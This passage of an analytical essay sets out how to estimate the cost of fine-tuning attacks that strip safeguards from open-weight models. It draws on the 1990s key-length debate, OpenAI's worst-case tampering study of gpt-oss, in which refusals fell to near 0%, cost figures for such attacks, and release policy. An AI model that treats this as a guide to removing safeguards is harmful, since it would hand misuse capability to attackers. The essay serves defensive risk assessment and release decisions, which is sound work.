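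Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller *share* of their pretraining compute to recover, whichever defence they had. In the Wikipedia experiment, recovery from strict filtering took about 5% as many tokens as the original training, counting the non-biology articles. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, at 10,000 steps, used less than 0.06%. The 5% figure can't be applied to the *Deep Ignorance* model, which is 27 times larger, but the comparison suggests that 10,000 steps was a short test for it.

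Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit of filtering might shrink again in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering substantially less effective. A stricter filter partly compensated, but it removed more useful text and made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

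## Using a cost curve to decide on a release

A cost curve shows how much harmful help an attacker can get from a model at each budget. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights also needs to know who might attack the model and how much they could spend. Cryptographers dealt with the same problem in the 1990s when they argued about how long encryption keys should be.

### Ranking attackers by budget

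In 1996, the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only with 40-bit keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie et al., 1996) showed how little protection this gave by sorting attackers by budget and calculating how quickly each could find a key with the best equipment they could afford.

| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
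|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The first two attackers use programmable chips that anyone could buy, and the others pay for custom chips. Whether a 56-bit key is long enough depends on who wants the data. Blaze and colleagues thought the key gave substantial protection against casual intruders and very little against a company willing to invest.

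They also allowed for cheaper computing in the future. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a key that must stay safe for 20 years needs about 14 extra bits. They therefore recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

The National Security Agency responded by estimating that a Cray supercomputer would need up to 453 days to search all 56-bit keys. In *NSA response to key length report*, Blaze and Diffie (1996) objected that general-purpose supercomputers are an uneconomical way to search for keys. A tester who measures a safeguard's breach cost with an inefficient attack makes the same mistake.

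Longer keys are almost no burden to users, so Blaze and colleagues could recommend protecting everyone against the richest attackers. A model developer doesn't have that option and must decide which attackers to leave unblocked.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model with extensive knowledge of hazardous biology. The figures in this example are invented. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 on a private test, and the developer has set the breach threshold at 0.45 in advance. Attackers' budgets include computing, data, paid help and the search for settings that work. The developer has tested two possible safeguards, and has attacked the best open-weight model already available just as hard.

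| Attacker | Budget | Existing model | New model, weak safeguard | New model, strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $100 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Skilled individual | $5,000 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Organised group | $100,000 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Large company | $5 million | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even a hobbyist can breach the model if it has the weak safeguard. With the strong one, the full curve crosses the threshold at $40,000, so only the last two attackers can afford to breach it.

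Attackers will use whichever model helps them more. The harm that a release adds for an attacker with budget b is therefore

added harm = max(0, H_new(b) − H_existing(b)).

With the strong safeguard, the release adds nothing for the hobbyist or the skilled individual, who would do better with the existing model. It adds 0.06 for the organised group and 0.17 for the company. With the weak safeguard, it adds between 0.15 and 0.17 for everyone.

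The developer also has to allow for falling costs, as Blaze and colleagues did. If the cost of the attack halves every year, the $40,000 breach will cost $5,000 in three years, which a skilled individual can afford. To keep skilled individuals out for five years, the breach would have to cost $160,000 today.

Published safeguards are much closer to the weak column. The reliable attack on TAR cost about $1.70 of compute, and the longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* cost less than $100.

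### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the expensive end of the curve before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

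They attacked gpt-oss-120b mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% while preserving general ability. To increase the model's biological capabilities, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

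They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek. The cybersecurity training made little difference. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

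OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" capability level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the available biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

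Wallace and colleagues did not attack the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which makes their comparison with gpt-oss cautious. But they acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that a better attack might have drawn more dangerous capabilities from gpt-oss.

The paper gives the imagined attacker's budget but not the number of training steps or how much compute OpenAI used. One figure shows a biology score rising during the attack, so OpenAI probably has much of the data for a cost curve. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Removing refusals is usually cheap, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could perhaps have achieved much of that improvement.

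OpenAI did not need the rest of the curve to make its decision, because if the most expensive attack leaves a model below the threshold, cheaper attacks of the same kind do too. If the most expensive attack crosses the threshold, the developer needs the rest of the curve to see whether attackers with less money can cross it too. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level.

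They did consider different kinds of attacker in one case. They extrapolated from repeated attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker searching public code for weaknesses might manage that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### What developers report and what governments ask for

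Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Apart from OpenAI's study, they found no mention of tampering tests, tamper-resistant training or staged release. They caution that a developer may have done such work without reporting it.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines reports that it fine-tuned its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and skills in areas such as biology and hacking. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight ones, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The paper gives no attack budget, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuning took minutes or weeks.

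Meta released a much larger model in October. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), reports additional safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and says the model met Meta's own release thresholds. The announcement mentions no fine-tuning attack, but it refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

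The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it for safeguards that are robust to adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. It does not specify an attack budget, so a developer could test a model against 50 steps or 50,000 and call either a test of robustness.

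Guidance in Britain and the United States is less binding. A 2025 overview from the UK AI Security Institute covers both tampering tests and staged release. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that, for now, the government monitor open-weight models for risks instead of restricting them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reviewed the responses of the EU, US, UK and China and concluded that current frameworks are not equipped for models whose safeguards users can remove. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that developers make release decisions on their own judgement, without shared standards. Requiring developers to state the attack budget would be a modest improvement, and they already have the information.

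### Cheap attacks and shared models

Casper and colleagues' objection that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars also applies to very large models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. Training it on 13.8 million tokens, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, would take about

6 × (42 × 10^9) × (13.8 × 10^6) = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

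At the H100 speed and price used earlier, that is about 2.4 H100-hours, or $7. The model is too big for one H100, so the attacker would have to rent many at once and lose some efficiency. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the bill would be about $66. Nobody has shown that this attack would work on Muse Spark Open, but the price of computing would stop almost no one from trying it.

This is a good argument against relying on current safeguards, and it is easier to see when the cost curve is in dollars, because "withstands 3,000 steps" sounds much more reassuring than "withstands $7 of computing".

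The objection that only one attacker has to pay to break the safeguard is harder to answer. In the worked example, a hobbyist gets 0.06 from the strongly protected model. If an organised group breaks the safeguard and uploads the result, the same hobbyist gets 0.48 and pays only to download and run the model.

The curve for a first attacker therefore can't show how many people will eventually be able to misuse a model. But it can help estimate how long the safeguard will last, if the developer also estimates how many people would both pay for the attack and share the result. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody spends the $40,000 and publishes the model. The chance of a public breach is then 22% in the first year and 52% within three years. If the attack costs $7, a public breach could happen on the day of release.

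The people who can afford an expensive attack may not be the ones who share models. A criminal group has reason to keep its modified model private, while hobbyists often upload theirs for others to use. Raising the cost beyond a hobbyist's budget could therefore considerably delay the public release of a modified model. But supporters could pool their money, so the developer should consider a community's combined budget as well as one member's.

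### AI agents and the price of expertise

Some safeguards may work partly because breaking them takes skill. An attacker might have to repair unstable training, write new code or search through dozens of settings. AI agents can increasingly do this kind of work. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo solved 65% of the software engineering tasks in an internal test, averaging 14 minutes and $1.41 per task.

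Breaking a safeguard may be harder than those tasks, and Ergo's score doesn't show that it could do so. But a developer who includes an engineer's salary in the estimated cost of a breach may greatly overestimate that cost. If the agent runs on the attacker's own computers, no provider would notice what it is doing, and the attacker may also have removed its refusals.

Testers could measure how much expertise still matters by giving someone with little experience training models a capable agent and a fixed budget, then plotting the result beside the experts' curve. If the two curves nearly coincide, expertise is no longer much of a barrier. Testers would need to repeat the test as agents improve, because an estimate based on last year's agents is likely to overstate the barrier.

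### Attackers who have other options

A national intelligence agency may be able to train an equally capable model from scratch, so it makes little sense to judge a safeguard by whether it would stop such an agency.

Many more people could use somebody else's model. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western ones before Muse Spark Open and one other American model appeared that October. In Amazon's December comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 on the DeepSWE programming test, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9. Even a perfect safeguard on Muse Spark Open would do little to prevent misuse that depends mainly on programming skill, as long as attackers could use Kimi instead.

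A safeguard is most valuable on a model that is clearly more capable than the downloadable alternatives in some dangerous area. The developer of such a model has the most reason to publish a full cost curve. Capability can differ by subject, so a model that is behind in programming could still be ahead in biology.

If developers compare each release only with existing models, small increases in harm can add up. For example, if five developers in turn each release a model that scores 0.03 higher than the last, each can call the added harm small, but together they have raised the score by 0.15. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could set one limit on the added harm and another on the total.

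### Choosing a threshold when release is yes or no

The curve is continuous, but the decision to publish is yes or no, so someone has to decide separately how much harmfulness is too much.

Test scores are a weak basis for deciding when a model counts as breached. The relearning experiments set the threshold at 60% on the WMDP biology questions, which was useful for comparing small models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists scores of 88% to 90% for several leading models on the same test. If one of those models scored 60% after tampering, it would still have lost much of its hazardous knowledge, so the same score could indicate successful tampering in a small model but substantial protection in a leading one. No particular score marks the point at which a model becomes useful to someone making a weapon, either.

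OpenAI's High level is closer to what matters because it refers to help that novices could use, but applying it takes expert judgement. Before they see the results, developers can at least write down the level, the tests they will use to judge it and the attackers they want to stop.

Until the weights are public, a developer also has options between withholding the model and releasing it. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, starting with a limited group who use the model through a monitored service. Later stages could let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, or give selected safety researchers access to the weights. If an attacker could push a model past the threshold for $7, its developer could stop at hosted fine-tuning, where it can still watch for misuse and cut off access. The developer can reconsider if defences outside the model improve or equally capable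 models become available.

### Which attackers a defence is meant for

In *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, proposes research on making it impossible, or at least expensive, to train a model towards a chosen harmful behaviour. Rosati also asks how researchers could measure the expense when a method only slows the attacker down.

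A reader asked Rosati what attack budget the defences were meant to withstand, since the attacks in the RepNoise tests were tiny compared with pretraining. The reader thought an open-source community trying to unlock a model might spend a million dollars or more. For a state or a large terrorist group, the reader suggested planning for 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The reader saw no promising way to resist attackers with that much money.

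Rosati agreed that the tested attacks were very small, and that these defences would make no difference to groups able to train their own models, but thought it worthwhile to stop everyone with less money. If governments could one day detect large training runs, a safeguard that forced attackers to train on that scale might also expose them.

The reader's figures lead to different answers for different models. Repeating the pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost about $900,000, so 1% to 10% of that is $9,000 to $90,000. A community with a million dollars could train its own version, and no safeguard on that model could stop it. For a model that cost $500 million to train, a million dollars is only 0.2% of the training cost, so a safeguard could in principle hold against the community, although no existing one has been shown to come close.

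### When a small increase in cost is worth having

A safeguard that adds a few hundred dollars to the cost of an attack would not stop a determined group, but it could still prevent some harm, including harm that starts with an accident. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, accidentally weakens its refusals, and then publishes it or offers it as a service. Malicious users can then exploit the model. Modest resistance may be enough in this case because the developer isn't searching for settings that break the safeguard. The relevant curve is the one for ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and it supports a claim about safety rather than security.

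A safeguard may also lead low-skilled attackers to give up early. Some people will type a harmful request into a model but won't rent a GPU, and others will try one published recipe and stop when it fails. This benefit lasts only until someone uploads an unlocked copy that is easy to find and run, and it is small if a comparable model without the safeguard is already available.

Delaying attackers is useful if defenders use the time. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. If repairs take six months and a safeguard would probably hold for a year, the safeguard could make an open release considerably safer. If it would hold for only an afternoon, the developer would do better to give defenders six months of early access before publishing the weights.
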